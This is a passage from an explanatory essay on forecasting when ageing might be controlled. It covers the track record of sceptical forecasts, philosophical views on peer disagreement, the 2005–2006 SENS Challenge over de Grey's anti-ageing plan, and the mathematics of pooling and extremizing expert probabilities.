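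Such lists don't show how often sceptics are wrong. Suppose experts declare 1,000 ideas unworkable for the next thirty years, and 950 of them don't work in that time. A writer could fill an article with blunders from the other fifty, and the article would look the same if the experts had been wrong 500 times. The lists leave out doubts that proved correct, such as those of the doctors who doubted in 1967 that people would hibernate by 2000. Muehlhauser points out that writers who think long-range forecasting works quote the forecasts that look prescient, while their opponents quote the failures.

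The least selective evidence on sceptical forecasts comes from Kahn and Wiener. Besides their 100 likely innovations, they listed ten radical possibilities that they did not expect by 2000, or perhaps ever, including a life expectancy of well over 150 years. They were right about all ten, but wrong about more than half of the innovations they expected by the same date.

Mullins and Fye and colleagues both found that forecasters name dates that are too early about as often as dates that are too late. But this comparison covers only events that have happened, since the error in a date can't be calculated until then. In Mullins's analysis, which dropped 12 extreme cases, 187 of 423 forecasts had not come true by the time she checked. Some of these gave the wrong figure for a given year, but the rest predicted things that still hadn't happened. The experts' dates were about six years too late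 on average for events that did happen, but two-thirds of the events they predicted had not happened at all.

The record therefore supports forecasts that something won't happen by a given date much better than forecasts that it will never happen, and it gives very little support to forecasts of a ceiling on a quantity that is still rising. A sceptic who says that medicine won't control ageing by 2060 is making the kind of forecast that usually comes true, but that doesn't justify a probability near zero. Someone who always predicted no new nuclear powers would have been right 88 percent of the time over 25 years, but would have had a Brier score more than twice the specialists', where a higher score means less accurate forecasts.

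### How wide a forecast should be

Mullins's figures are a rough guide to how wide a forecast's range should be. Of her 423 forecasts, 36 percent came true inside the 30 percent window, 20 percent came true outside it, and 44 percent had not come true. A forecaster in 2026 whose best guess for control of ageing is 2067 has a window from 2055 to 2079. By this record, she should give those 25 years a probability of about 36 percent, though many people who name a date would give them 80 or 90 percent. Davidson's formula, with N set so that the median falls in 2067, gives the window only 16 percent. Neither figure is precise, but both suggest that she should leave a large share of her probability for dates after 2100.

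Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for energy costs in 2030 than the models that had outperformed them.

A trend deserves more weight than a judgment when it has run for a long time, it measures the quantity being forecast, and its causes have not changed. Extra detail can make a forecast worse. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested this on 2,393 predictions of whether particular technical capabilities would advance in a given year between 2005 and 2023. A model that used only four measures of past advances did better in most years than one that added twenty indicators about the products on sale. The larger model's higher probabilities were too high.

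According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, experts are often the only source of cost forecasts for emerging technologies because no cost data exist. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. For solar and wind power, the resulting ranges overlapped 83 to 100 percent with actual costs, while experts who estimated costs directly did poorly. A funder could likewise ask gerontologists how many tissues a therapy must reach and how long each trial takes, then estimate the date from how long comparable therapies took.

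Life expectancy in the leading populations is now about 85 for both sexes together. At the average pace since 1990 it would reach 100 near the end of the century, and at Oeppen and Vaupel's pace in the 2080s. Reaching 100 by 2062, the Metaculus median, would take gains of about 0.4 years annually, double the recent rate. A treatment that slowed ageing could produce gains that fast, but a forecaster who relies on one needs a probability for the treatment itself, which trends in life expectancy can't provide.

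## Whose judgment to trust

Few people can work out how likely a treatment for ageing is, so most have to rely on someone else's judgment. Experts on ageing disagree, and each also has to decide how much a colleague's disagreement should change her mind. Philosophers have mainly studied this question for *epistemic peers*, people who are about equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter.

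### Splitting the bill

Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20 percent tip and split the total evenly. One does the sum in her head and gets $43 each, while another gets $45. Over many dinners the two have usually agreed, and when they haven't, each has been right half the time. Neither is tired or drunk tonight. The philosopher David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, thinks that she should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. This is the *equal weight view*, and the argument for it has four steps:

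1. Before doing the sum, she thought that if they disagreed, each would be equally likely to be right.
2. Her own working now looks correct to her, but she expected that, and her friend's working looks correct to her friend.
3. Any reason to trust her own answer more must be independent of the working in dispute. Otherwise she is arguing that her friend must be wrong because the answer is $43.
4. She has no independent reason, so she should still think each of them equally likely to be right.

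Most of the dispute is about step 3. Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends it by imagining two equally good judges of close horse races. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is 70 percent confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements she will believe that she got about seventy right and her friend about thirty, and conclude that she is the better judge without having checked a single result. Elga considers this absurd.

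If the friend had said $450 each, more than the whole bill, the diner could safely stick to $43. She has compared her answer with the total, a check that rarely goes wrong, and her friend evidently hasn't. Elga's rule covers this case too, because the circumstances of the disagreement include her finding her friend's answer absurd. She should trust her own answer as much as she would have expected to, before doing the sum, in those circumstances.

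The rule also applies when one judge is better than the other. In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor is 65 percent confident in one diagnosis and her colleague is 65 percent confident in another. If the colleague is slightly more reliable, a patient would want the colleague's treatment, so the doctor should move more than halfway toward the colleague's view. It would be strange if she could keep her original view when the two were equally reliable.

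### Reasons to hold firm

Thomas Kelly (2006), by contrast, argued in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that disagreement alone is no good reason to change one's view. If the bill really does come to $43 each, the numbers support $43 whatever anyone else thinks, and only the friend has made a mistake. Christensen replies that a diner could use the same argument against seventeen arithmetic whizzes who all got $45. Ignoring them would be irrational even if she were right, because she can't tell from her own reasoning alone whether she has made a mistake.

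Kelly (2011) takes a more moderate position, the *total evidence view*, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. A peer's opinion is evidence, but so is everything the two peers were judging, and neither makes the other irrelevant. Suppose the research supports a 10 percent credence that ageing will be controlled by 2100. Ann judges the research correctly and says 10 percent, while Ben misjudges it and says 50 percent.

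| View | Ann should move to | Ben should move to |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 30% | 30% |
| Extra weight for one's own opinion | between 10% and 30% | between 30% and 50% |
| Only the original evidence counts | 10% | 10% |
| Total evidence | between 10% and 30% | between 10% and 30% |

Kelly is also a permissivist, and if the research permitted both 10 and 50 percent, Ann and Ben could each stay put.

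The equal weight view has an awkward result when both people have reasoned badly. If Ann had said 50 percent and Ben 70, they would meet at 60, and their agreement would seem to make 60 percent reasonable although the research supports 10. Christensen can answer that they are still at fault for misreading the research, and have only avoided the further mistake of ignoring each other. Kelly is right that avoiding that mistake doesn't make their final credence a good one. But Kelly's view is hard to follow in practice, because Ben believes the research supports 50 percent and will think Ann should move.

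The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that the equal weight view also undermines itself, because many able philosophers reject it and so anyone who accepts it should lose confidence in it. Christensen accepts this, and joked in an interview with 3:16 AM that he was probably a little more confident in his view than it allows.

### Why it is hard to find a peer on ageing

The diner knows that her friend is a peer because the two have checked many bills. Nobody has a track record of correct answers about controlling ageing, so a biologist has to judge her critics some other way, most obviously by how well they reason about ageing. But if she marks a critic down for doubting that gene delivery will work, she is already assuming that it will.

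Elga illustrates the difficulty with the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about whether people have souls, what rights are and when doctors may withhold treatment. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion either, however clever Beth is. Elga concludes that Ann needn't treat Beth as a peer. If Ann sets aside everything connected with the dispute, she has no definite opinion of Beth's judgment on such matters.

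De Grey and Estep similarly disagreed about mutations, telomere genes and what gene therapy could do, as well as about SENS itself, so each had grounds for thinking the other a poor judge. This reasoning makes it too easy to dismiss critics, because anyone with an unusual theory can conclude that every opponent is wrong about related matters. Elga accepts that people will defer most to those who already agree with them on such matters, but he says they should still defer far more than most people do. The two sides could avoid this problem by forecasting the same mouse experiments, which would give them a shared track record that doesn't depend on either side's theory.

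Scientists in some fields doubt dissenters more readily than those in others. Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,367 people, including climate scientists and cosmic-ray physicists, for *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*. They asked whether two equally well-informed experts could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data. On a scale from 1 to 7, the physicists averaged 4.8 and the climate scientists 3.6. Climate scientists were also more inclined to doubt that a dissenter was well informed, perhaps because so many pundits pose as experts on their subject.

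Gerontologists have contended with elixir sellers for centuries, and their suspicion may likewise be a sensible habit that sometimes leads them to suspect the wrong person. Finkel (2010) reported in GQ that some of them thought even calling de Grey a peer tainted the profession.

### Goldman's tests for an outsider

A person with no training in biology isn't a peer of the experts on ageing, and she needs a way to choose between them when she can't follow their arguments. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman described five kinds of evidence she could use.

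| Evidence | What an outsider finds in the dispute over SENS |
|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives, and how each answers the other | Mostly too technical, though she can see who leaves objections unanswered |
| How many other experts agree | Most gerontologists who have taken a side reject SENS |
| What others who can judge expertise think, including credentials | De Grey has a Cambridge doctorate in biology but no training in experiments, while his critics run laboratories |
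| Interests and biases | Grants reward caution, and donors reward early dates |
| Past record | Neither side has a record on controlling ageing |

Goldman thought that an expert's past record might be the best evidence a layperson can get. A layperson who can't follow the calculations behind an eclipse forecast can still check whether the eclipse happens. For ageing, she has to use experts' records on related questions. Olshansky's good forecast about life expectancy is a reason to trust him on mortality, but a much weaker reason to trust him on whether engineers can deliver genes to most of the body's cells.

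A writer for Econlib proposed a simpler rule after reading opposite dietary advice from two doctors, David Sinclair, who recommends little protein, and Peter Attia, who recommends a lot. When experts seem equally well supported, he sides with the one who makes the more modest claim, because modest claims have higher prior probabilities. He therefore chose Attia, who hopes to add eight to ten years to his life, over Sinclair, who argues that ageing is optional.

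This is a sound way to compare those two claims about ageing. It helps much less with protein, since eating less of it is no more extraordinary than eating more. One commenter pointed out that neither man specialises in protein and looked up researchers who do. He found that they broadly agreed with one another but disagreed with both men.

### Ten experts from one school

Goldman warned that counting experts can mislead. If a guru's followers would repeat his opinion whether or not it was true, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own.

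Suppose an expert is twice as likely to call control of ageing this century impossible if it is impossible as if it is possible. If ten experts reach that verdict independently, their combined likelihood ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a listener who started with a 50 percent probability that control is possible should drop to about 0.1 percent. But if nine of them are repeating what the tenth taught them, the ratio is 2, and the listener should drop only to about 33 percent.

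Most real groups fall between these cases. People who trained together share mistakes, but they also share knowledge, and some would have noticed if their teacher was wrong. Nine people signed Estep and colleagues' critique of SENS, four from the University of Washington and three from the Buck Institute. If colleagues at the same institution always agreed, the nine signatures would count as four opinions, and the ratio would fall from 512 to 16. The signatories also chose to join a critique, so their agreement shows little about how many of their colleagues declined to sign.

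De Grey's supporters have the same problem. If someone learned the seven kinds of damage from his book, their agreement isn't independent evidence that there are seven.

### The SENS Challenge

In July 2005 the magazine Technology Review tried to get experts to judge SENS openly. Early that year it had published a sceptical profile of de Grey, and its editor, Jason Pontin, had called him a "troll". Readers complained that neither piece showed what was wrong with his ideas. Pontin promised to find a working biogerontologist who would. But according to *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge*, a post on Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for longer lives, the biologists who criticised SENS to him in private refused to do so in public. Pontin could think of two explanations. Either they thought SENS too silly to be worth their time, or they had rejected it without examining it.

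So he offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist working on ageing who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". The magazine put up half, and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had co-founded, put up the rest. De Grey expected to benefit even if nobody entered, because he thought that his colleagues' silence would make him more credible. One reader commented that no sensible expert would accept such a high bar. Pontin needed until March 2006 to assemble five judges:

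- Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's laboratory for computer science and AI
- Anita Goel, a physician and physicist who ran the company Nanobiosym
- Vikram Kumar, a pathologist who also ran a technology company
- Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer
- Craig Venter, who had helped to sequence the human genome

Three of the five entries met the terms. Fight Aging!'s *Judge the SENS Challengers For Yourself* (2006) summarises them and de Grey's rebuttals. Estep and his eight co-signers argued that SENS was pseudoscience. Charles Mobbs argued that it treated the symptoms of ageing instead of the causes, and de Grey answered that it targets damage that builds up before any symptoms appear. Bret Weinstein, a doctoral student, argued that SENS could not defeat ageing completely. De Grey replied that a plan giving middle-aged people a few more decades of healthy life would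 still deserve discussion. He was right about the rules, since a plan can fail at its main aim and still be worth debating.

The judges announced in July 2006 that nobody had won, though they agreed that Estep's entry was the most eloquent. *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?* (Crabsallover, 2010) reposted Myhrvold's summary, which placed SENS among untested ideas that some people may find intriguing and others may doubt. Myhrvold would be surprised if most of de Grey's claims were correct, but thought that Estep's team had been too quick to call names. Venter wrote that Estep's team had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion, and that its proponents "have not made a compelling case for it".

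Pontin still paid Estep's team the magazine's $10,000 for careful scholarship, and the team gave it to the American Federation for Aging Research. David Gobel, who directed the Methuselah Foundation, said in Live Science's *One Quest for Immortality Not Quite Science, Experts Say* that the team had lost and that the payment was "a perversion of the competition".

### Gerontology or engineering

Estep's team published a dissent on the day of the verdict. They objected that nobody on the panel had relevant expertise and that its members had selected themselves from a larger pool the magazine had invited. They also complained that the judges had ignored their evidence that de Grey misrepresented other people's research. The team noted that all three entrants had made this accusation independently. Their agreement makes the accusation stronger than a single complaint would be, though people who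 thought de Grey honest were unlikely to enter a contest to discredit his plan.

De Grey also thought that the judges knew almost nothing about SENS, but he drew the opposite conclusion. In Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the SENS Challenge Result*, he argued that people who had studied the plan only briefly were bound to doubt it, so their willingness to call it debatable counted more in his favour. This argument is weak because judges who can't follow the technical objections will struggle to say that any plan has been refuted, even a worthless one.

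The objection about the judges' expertise is too sweeping, since Kumar was a pathologist and Venter a leading geneticist, but none of the five judges specialised in ageing. Most of them thought the critics lacked engineering expertise, because de Grey had described SENS as an engineering project and the critics hadn't assessed it as one. Brooks wrote, "I have no confidence that they understand engineering." The critics could fairly object to that, since their entry mentioned their hands-on experience of engineering organisms to live longer.

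Engineers can succeed without a complete theory. As a supporter of SENS argued in Fight Aging!'s *On the SENS Challenge Result*, people built bridges long before they had modern mathematics or materials science. But a bridge builder soon finds out whether a bridge stands, and nobody gets such quick answers about human lifespan.

No single profession is expert on the whole of SENS. Cell biologists can best judge whether stem cells can manage without the telomere genes, and gene therapists can best judge whether a virus can carry a gene into most of the body's cells. Engineers and forecasters have more relevant experience of how long a project takes when several parts don't exist yet. Anyone who understands probability can check how a critic or a supporter combined the estimates for the parts. A funder should therefore ask different people about different parts, and give a gerontologist's overall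 estimate extra weight only where it depends on gerontology.

Estep and colleagues wrote that only people with many years of specialised training can judge the technical merits of new science. They offered everyone else a list of twenty warning signs of pseudoscience about lifespan. Some are useful, such as misrepresenting cited papers. Others would condemn almost any ambitious project, such as depending on technology that doesn't exist yet, as the Apollo programme did when Kennedy announced it. Several concern the proposer's manners, which are weak evidence about whether his therapies would work.

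### "Not shown to be worthless" is not a probability

The verdict is compatible with almost any credence in SENS, though it is easy to mistake for an endorsement. The Week's *Mr. Immortality* cited the contest to support the statement that de Grey may be wrong but is "not nuts", which is a fair summary of what the judges decided. Debate takes few resources, so a plan with a 1 percent chance of working can be worth debating, and a judge who gave SENS that chance would have voted the same way as one who gave it 40 percent.

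The rules also put the burden of proof on the critics. If a panel like this one would decline to condemn 95 percent of plans that would eventually work and 70 percent of plans that wouldn't, the likelihood ratio is about 1.4. Someone who gave SENS a 5 percent chance before the verdict should then give it just under 7 percent afterwards. Myhrvold's remark that he would be surprised if most of the claims were right is more informative. It suggests he saw well under a 50 percent chance that even four of the seven repairs would work.

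### The case for strong modesty

The physician Gregory Lewis argued in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017) that people should defer to others much more than they usually do. In his main example, two peers who have shared all their reasons still disagree about whether a tree is an oak. If one puts the probability at 80 percent and the other at 40, an onlooker who knows only that they are equally reliable should say 60. The peers have no better reason than the onlooker to favour either estimate, so they should say 60 too.

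The same reasoning applies when the other party is a whole profession. Someone who reads de Grey's book and finds it convincing is one fallible judge among many, and most of the others know more biology. Lewis therefore separates a person's own impression of a question from what she should believe all things considered. She can form her impression as independently as she likes, but her belief should follow the people best placed to judge, with her impression counting as one opinion among theirs.

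People could still pursue unpopular ideas. A researcher can spend ten years on a therapy that she thinks has a 5 percent chance of working, if success would be valuable enough. Christensen allows that science may benefit when researchers are overconfident about their pet hypotheses, but he doesn't think this makes their confidence rational.

Lewis's argument is strongest where it is clear who the best judges are. On ageing this is unclear, because separate polls of gerontologists, gene therapists and forecasters would give different answers. The modest person still has to use her own judgment to choose among these groups or decide how much weight to give each.

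### Yudkowsky's case against it

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that how far to trust a consensus depends on what people gain by correcting it. If a large company's shares are obviously too cheap, traders can make money by buying them, so an amateur who thinks she has spotted such an error is almost certainly wrong. A central bank's governors gain nothing personally by admitting their policy is mistaken, so an outsider who follows good economists may see the error first. He gave the Bank of Japan as an example, believing it had kept money too tight for years.

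His most practical example concerned his wife's winter depression, which ordinary light boxes hadn't cured. He found no study that had tried far more light, so he filled their home with bright bulbs and reported that it seemed to work. He could think of this without being a better scientist than the researchers, because none of them had much incentive to test it. He also objects to the argument that cranks think they are exceptions too, because a crank's overconfidence is no reason for someone with good evidence to ignore that evidence.

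The weakness of this approach is that a crank can also blame bad incentives. De Grey says gerontologists keep quiet to protect their grants, which would sound just as plausible if SENS were hopeless. Bad incentives can be a reason to suspect that a consensus is wrong, but they don't show in which direction. Yudkowsky could also test his idea in one winter for the price of some light bulbs, but nobody can test a forecast for 2100 that way.

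### When to stand apart from the specialists

The formula that allows for an unsound argument also tells an outsider how far her own should move her, once she has guessed how often arguments of that kind turn out to be right. Suppose that specialists give control of ageing by 2100 a 5 percent chance, and that her argument, if sound, would justify 50 percent. If the specialists have studied it and rejected it, she might guess that one such argument in twenty is sound. Her credence should then be

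0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.07

If they have never considered it, because it concerns something outside their field, she might guess one in four:

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.16

She has more than tripled the specialists' figure but is still far from the 50 percent that her argument alone would suggest. The guesses of one in twenty and one in four matter more than the details of the argument, and she should choose them before she becomes attached to the conclusion.

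A larger departure from the specialists' estimate is easiest to justify when people outside their field can check the argument. If a gerontologist multiplied the chances of three therapies as though they were independent, when all three need the same gene-delivery method, a statistician who knew no biology could show her the mistake. Someone who extrapolated solar prices in 2010 had a similar advantage over the energy experts, because the price record was public and the rule was simple. In both cases the outsider can accept everything the specialists know about their subject and still reach a different estimate.

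A departure from the specialists' estimate is much harder to justify when it depends on their being wrong about their own subject. Suppose de Grey's argument about evolution has persuaded a reader that mutations do no harm apart from causing cancer. Biologists can test that claim, and they still dispute it. She would find the argument just as convincing if she had missed a flaw in it, and she has read few of the papers that might reveal one. On this point she should stay close to the specialists' estimate, and if their estimates differ, she needs a way to combine them.

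## Combining conflicting probabilities

Suppose three specialists put the chance that medicine will control ageing by 2100 at 1, 10 and 90 percent, and a funder has no reason to trust one of them more than the others. Under the equal weight view, she should count them equally, but there are several ways to do that. *Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities into one by a formula, and when the probabilities are this far apart, the choice of formula greatly affects the result.

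### Three formulas

The *linear average* adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of people. The *median* is the middle probability when they are sorted. The *geometric mean of odds* multiplies the odds of all n people, takes the nth root and converts the result to a probability. The specialists' odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 9, which multiply to 1/99. The cube root of that is 0.216, which converts to a probability of 0.216/1.216, or about 18 percent.

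| Specialists' figures | Linear average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 90% | 33% | 10% | 4% |
| 1%, 10%, 99% | 37% | 10% | 32% |

When the sceptic moves from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, her odds become a hundred times longer, but the linear average hardly changes. The geometric mean falls from 18 percent to 4 percent. This sensitivity is an advantage if the sceptic knows something the others don't. Suppose two gerontologists who have read only the published results give a drug trial a 20 percent chance of success, and a member of the trial's safety board, who has seen the unpublished data, gives it 0.1 percent. The linear average is 13 percent and the geometric mean is 4 percent. If she had said one in a million, the linear average would still be 13 percent, but the geometric mean would be 0.4 percent.

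The same sensitivity is a drawback if the sceptic is overconfident, because a single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero. The median limits the influence of a single extreme estimate, but it does so even when that estimate comes from someone well informed.

### What each formula preserves

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares formulas for combining probabilities by the properties a good one should have. One such property is that splitting a question into parts should not change the answer. Suppose Ann and Ben both give control of ageing by 2100 a 50 percent chance but disagree about when it will come. A formula with this property that gives 50 percent when applied to their overall probabilities will also give 50 percent when applied to each period separately and the results are added.

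| | By 2060 | 2061 to 2100 | Not by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Ben | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Linear average | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Geometric pooling | 22% | 22% | 56% |

With three options, geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each option, here 20, 20 and 50 percent, and scales the results up to add to 100. The pooled chance of control by 2100 is then 44 percent, although Ann and Ben both said 50. If the funder had asked only about 2100, the same method would have given 50. Medians may not add to 100 percent. If a third person says 20, 20 and 60 percent, the medians are 20, 20 and 50, which add to 90.

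Ideally, a pooling method also gives the same probability whether the funder pools before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the three specialists learn of a result that they all consider ten times as likely if control is coming as if it isn't. The funder could pool their old figures and then update, or let them update and then pool.

| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
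| Linear average | 84% | 54% |
| Median | 53% | 53% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 68% | 68% |

Statisticians call a formula for combining probabilities *externally Bayesian* if it gives the same result whether you update on new evidence before or after combining them. Without this property, someone who controls the release of a result could change a panel's combined probability by choosing when to announce it.

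When a question has more than two possible answers, only linear averages, with equal or unequal weights, preserve any opinion everyone shares and make the pooled figure for each event depend only on people's figures for that event. But unless one person gets all the weight, a linear average can give a different result depending on whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling, so no formula has all three properties. The statisticians Christian Genest and James Zidek compared the two kinds of pooling in a 1986 review.

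Neither kind preserves independence either, which matters for a plan with several parts. Suppose Ann gives each of the seven SENS repairs a 90 percent chance, Ben gives each 10 percent, and both think the repairs are independent. Ann then gives the whole plan a 48 percent chance and Ben gives it one in ten million, so the linear average is 24 percent. A funder who instead averages their figures for each repair gets 50 percent for each, which multiplies to 0.8 percent for the whole plan. The 24 percent figure is better because the repairs are not independent for someone who can't tell which expert to believe. If the first repair works, Ann is probably right about the others too.

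Dietrich and List warn that if an expert's weight varies from one event to another, the pooled probabilities may not sum correctly, which complicates the advice to ask different people about different parts. A funder can avoid the problem by asking each specialist for the chance that her part works given that the earlier parts have worked, and then multiplying the answers.

### When experts know different things

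All three formulas give a figure between the lowest and highest forecasts, but sometimes the right answer lies outside that range. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each correctly gives a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. If they saw the same flip, the pooled answer is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, each flip doubles the odds, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the pooled answer is 4/5. The forecasts alone can't show which case applies.

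Pushing a pooled figure further from the middle is called *extremizing*. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power a:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a

In the coin example, a = 2 turns odds of 2 into odds of 4. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this often helps. Each forecaster knows that she is missing information, so she sensibly keeps her figure closer to 50 percent than her own evidence would suggest. The group has more information than any one member, but averaging their figures keeps all of that caution. The second reason applies only to linear averages. If the best estimate is 99 percent, a forecaster's random error can raise her figure by at most one point but lower it by many, so errors pull the average towards 50 percent.

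Baron and colleagues tested the method on forecasts about international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The best powers ranged from 1.8 to 3.1 and were smaller for people who rated themselves more expert, presumably because they felt they were missing less information. Extremizing cut the average Brier score of the less expert half from 0.196 to 0.139, better than the 0.148 that the more expert half reached with its own best power. But they chose the powers that worked best on the same questions they were scoring, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller. They also mention other cases where the best power was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

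Extremizing makes a forecast worse when the forecasters have the same information. If both saw the same flip, a funder who announces 4/5 has an expected Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.22 if she announces 2/3. If they saw different flips, announcing 2/3 instead of 4/5 would worsen her expected score by the same amount. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the general rule that the less the forecasters' information overlaps, the more one should extremize.

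Pushing a combined forecast away from 50 percent can also move it in the wrong direction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) argues that we should measure extremeness from the forecasters' shared base rate. It rains on about one day in ten in Phoenix, Arizona, so a forecast of 40 percent there is more extreme than one of 30, although it is nearer to 50. Similarly, if three gerontologists start from a base rate of 10 percent for control of ageing and each arrive at 30 percent, making their combined forecast more extreme means raising it above 30, whereas pushing it away from 50 would lower it.

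| What lies behind the three forecasts | Best pooled figure |
|---|---|
| All three interpreted the same studies in the same way | 30% |
| All started at 10%, and each found separate evidence | 86% |
| All started at 50%, and each found separate evidence | 7% |

In the second row, each gerontologist's evidence multiplied the odds by 27/7, from 1/9 to 3/7. Three such pieces of evidence multiply the odds by about 57. Extremizing from 50 percent would push the estimate below 30 percent, when it should rise above it.

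Gerontologists mostly read the same mouse studies, so their situation is much closer to the first row than the second. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that shared information weakens the case for extremizing and can justify a pooled probability less extreme than the average.

### Pooling without knowing the experts' evidence

A funder often doesn't know what probabilities the experts started from or how much their evidence overlaps. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) look for formulas that keep the funder's worst-case *regret* as small as possible, an approach called *minimax*. Regret is how much worse her expected Brier score is than that of someone who has all the experts' evidence. She can always keep it to 0.25 or less by ignoring the experts and saying 50 percent.

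No formula guarantees more than that without some assumption about the experts. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, two people each see a different one, and the question is whether the coins match. Each person gives a probability of 50 percent, although together they know the answer.

She can do much better if she knows that one of two experts has all the other's information and more, even if she can't tell which one. The linear average then has a worst-case regret of 0.0625, which occurs when one expert knows nothing and says 50 percent while the other knows the answer, leaving the average 25 points off. The best possible formula reduces the worst-case regret to 0.0225 by giving more weight to forecasts near 0 or 100 percent. It weights each forecast x by 1/(x(1 − x)), or by the square root of that if the two forecasts are more than 40 points apart. The square-root version is equivalent to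 taking the geometric mean of odds. For the sceptic at 10 percent and the optimist at 60, it gives 29 percent, compared with 35 for the linear average.

Arieli and colleagues prove that as the number of experts grows, the worst-case guarantee of any formula for combining their probabilities approaches that of always saying 50 percent, even if the experts' evidence is independent and of the same quality. Suppose that three-quarters of a thousand experts say 75 percent and the rest say 25, for an average of 62.5. With so many experts, the event is almost certainly true if they all started at 50 percent, because their combined evidence favours it, but almost certainly false if they all started at 70 percent, because the evidence then counts against it. This is a worst case, and an actual panel may be easier to pool, but the funder still has good reason to ask each expert what she believed before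 she looked at the evidence.

### Rival theories

A linear average is the right formula when the figures come from rival theories and one of the theories is true. Suppose a funder gives half her credence to a theory on which control of ageing by 2100 has a 90 percent chance, and half to one on which it has a 1 percent chance. Then

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.455

This is the same calculation that allowed for the chance that an argument is unsound. The geometric mean of odds would give 23 percent, which is wrong here. If a fair coin flip decides each round between two urns, one with 90 red balls in 100 and the other with 1, a player who draws one ball a round will draw about 455 red ones in 1,000 rounds. Anyone who sold bets on red priced at 23 percent would pay out about twice what she took in. The same applies to averaging across possible worlds, because control being nearly impossible in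 one world doesn't make it less likely in the others.

The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1 percent from one expert and 10 percent from another and can't tell which to trust. If one of them is right, she should use the average, 5.5 percent, rather than the geometric mean, 3.2 percent. The choice between the two methods can reverse a decision. If one theory gives 6 percent and another gives 0.1 percent, the foundation that needed a probability above 2.5 percent to justify its grant would make the grant using the average, which is about 3 percent, but refuse it using the geometric mean, which is 0.8 percent.

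The order of updating also mattered because the specialists hold rival theories. If one of the three has the right theory, the funder should pool their probabilities before updating, which gives 84 percent. The favourable result made the optimist's theory more credible, because that theory had given it a higher probability, so the optimist's weight should rise from one-third to about three-quarters. Letting all three update and then weighting them equally leaves out this change.

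A specialist who says 90 percent may mean "if my theory is right" or may already have allowed for being wrong, and seldom makes clear which. Figures that assume the specialist's theory is right call for a linear average, weighted by the credence each theory deserves. When the figures already allow for error and come from people who have studied the same evidence, the case for geometric pooling is stronger. Dietrich and List recommend it there, and recommend multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them when each person's evidence is private.

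### What one number hides

Neither of the funder's theories supports her figure of 45.5 percent. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration on AI ended with median estimates of 0.12 and 20 percent, and the average of about 10 percent matches neither group's view.

The pooled number also leaves out what she could gain by finding out more. Suppose a programme costs $20 million and will be worth $40 million if control arrives by 2100. At 45.5 percent its expected value is $18.2 million, so she should decline. But a laboratory study might be able to show which of her two theories is right. Half the time it would show that the optimistic theory is right, and the programme would then be worth $36 million, a profit of $16 million. The study is therefore worth up to $8 million to her. A funder with a single theory that gives 45.5 percent would also decline the programme, but the study would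 be worth nothing to her.

A funder can avoid this loss by recording each theory, its weight and the probability it implies, and calculating the pooled figure only when a decision requires it.

### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

So far the specialists have counted equally, but some forecasters are better than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to measure the difference, which he called the *classical model*. Experts give three values for each quantity they are asked about, which they think the true figure has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of falling below. The questions include perhaps ten *calibration questions*, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn but the experts don't.

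Each expert gets a calibration score and an information score. The calibration score is the probability that someone with perfectly calibrated ranges would fit the true answers at least as badly as she did. If her 90 percent ranges miss five answers out of ten, that probability is tiny, because a calibrated expert would miss that many only about once in 600 tries. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. The analysts multiply the two scores to get her weight, give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, and take a linear average of the experts' forecasts using these weights.

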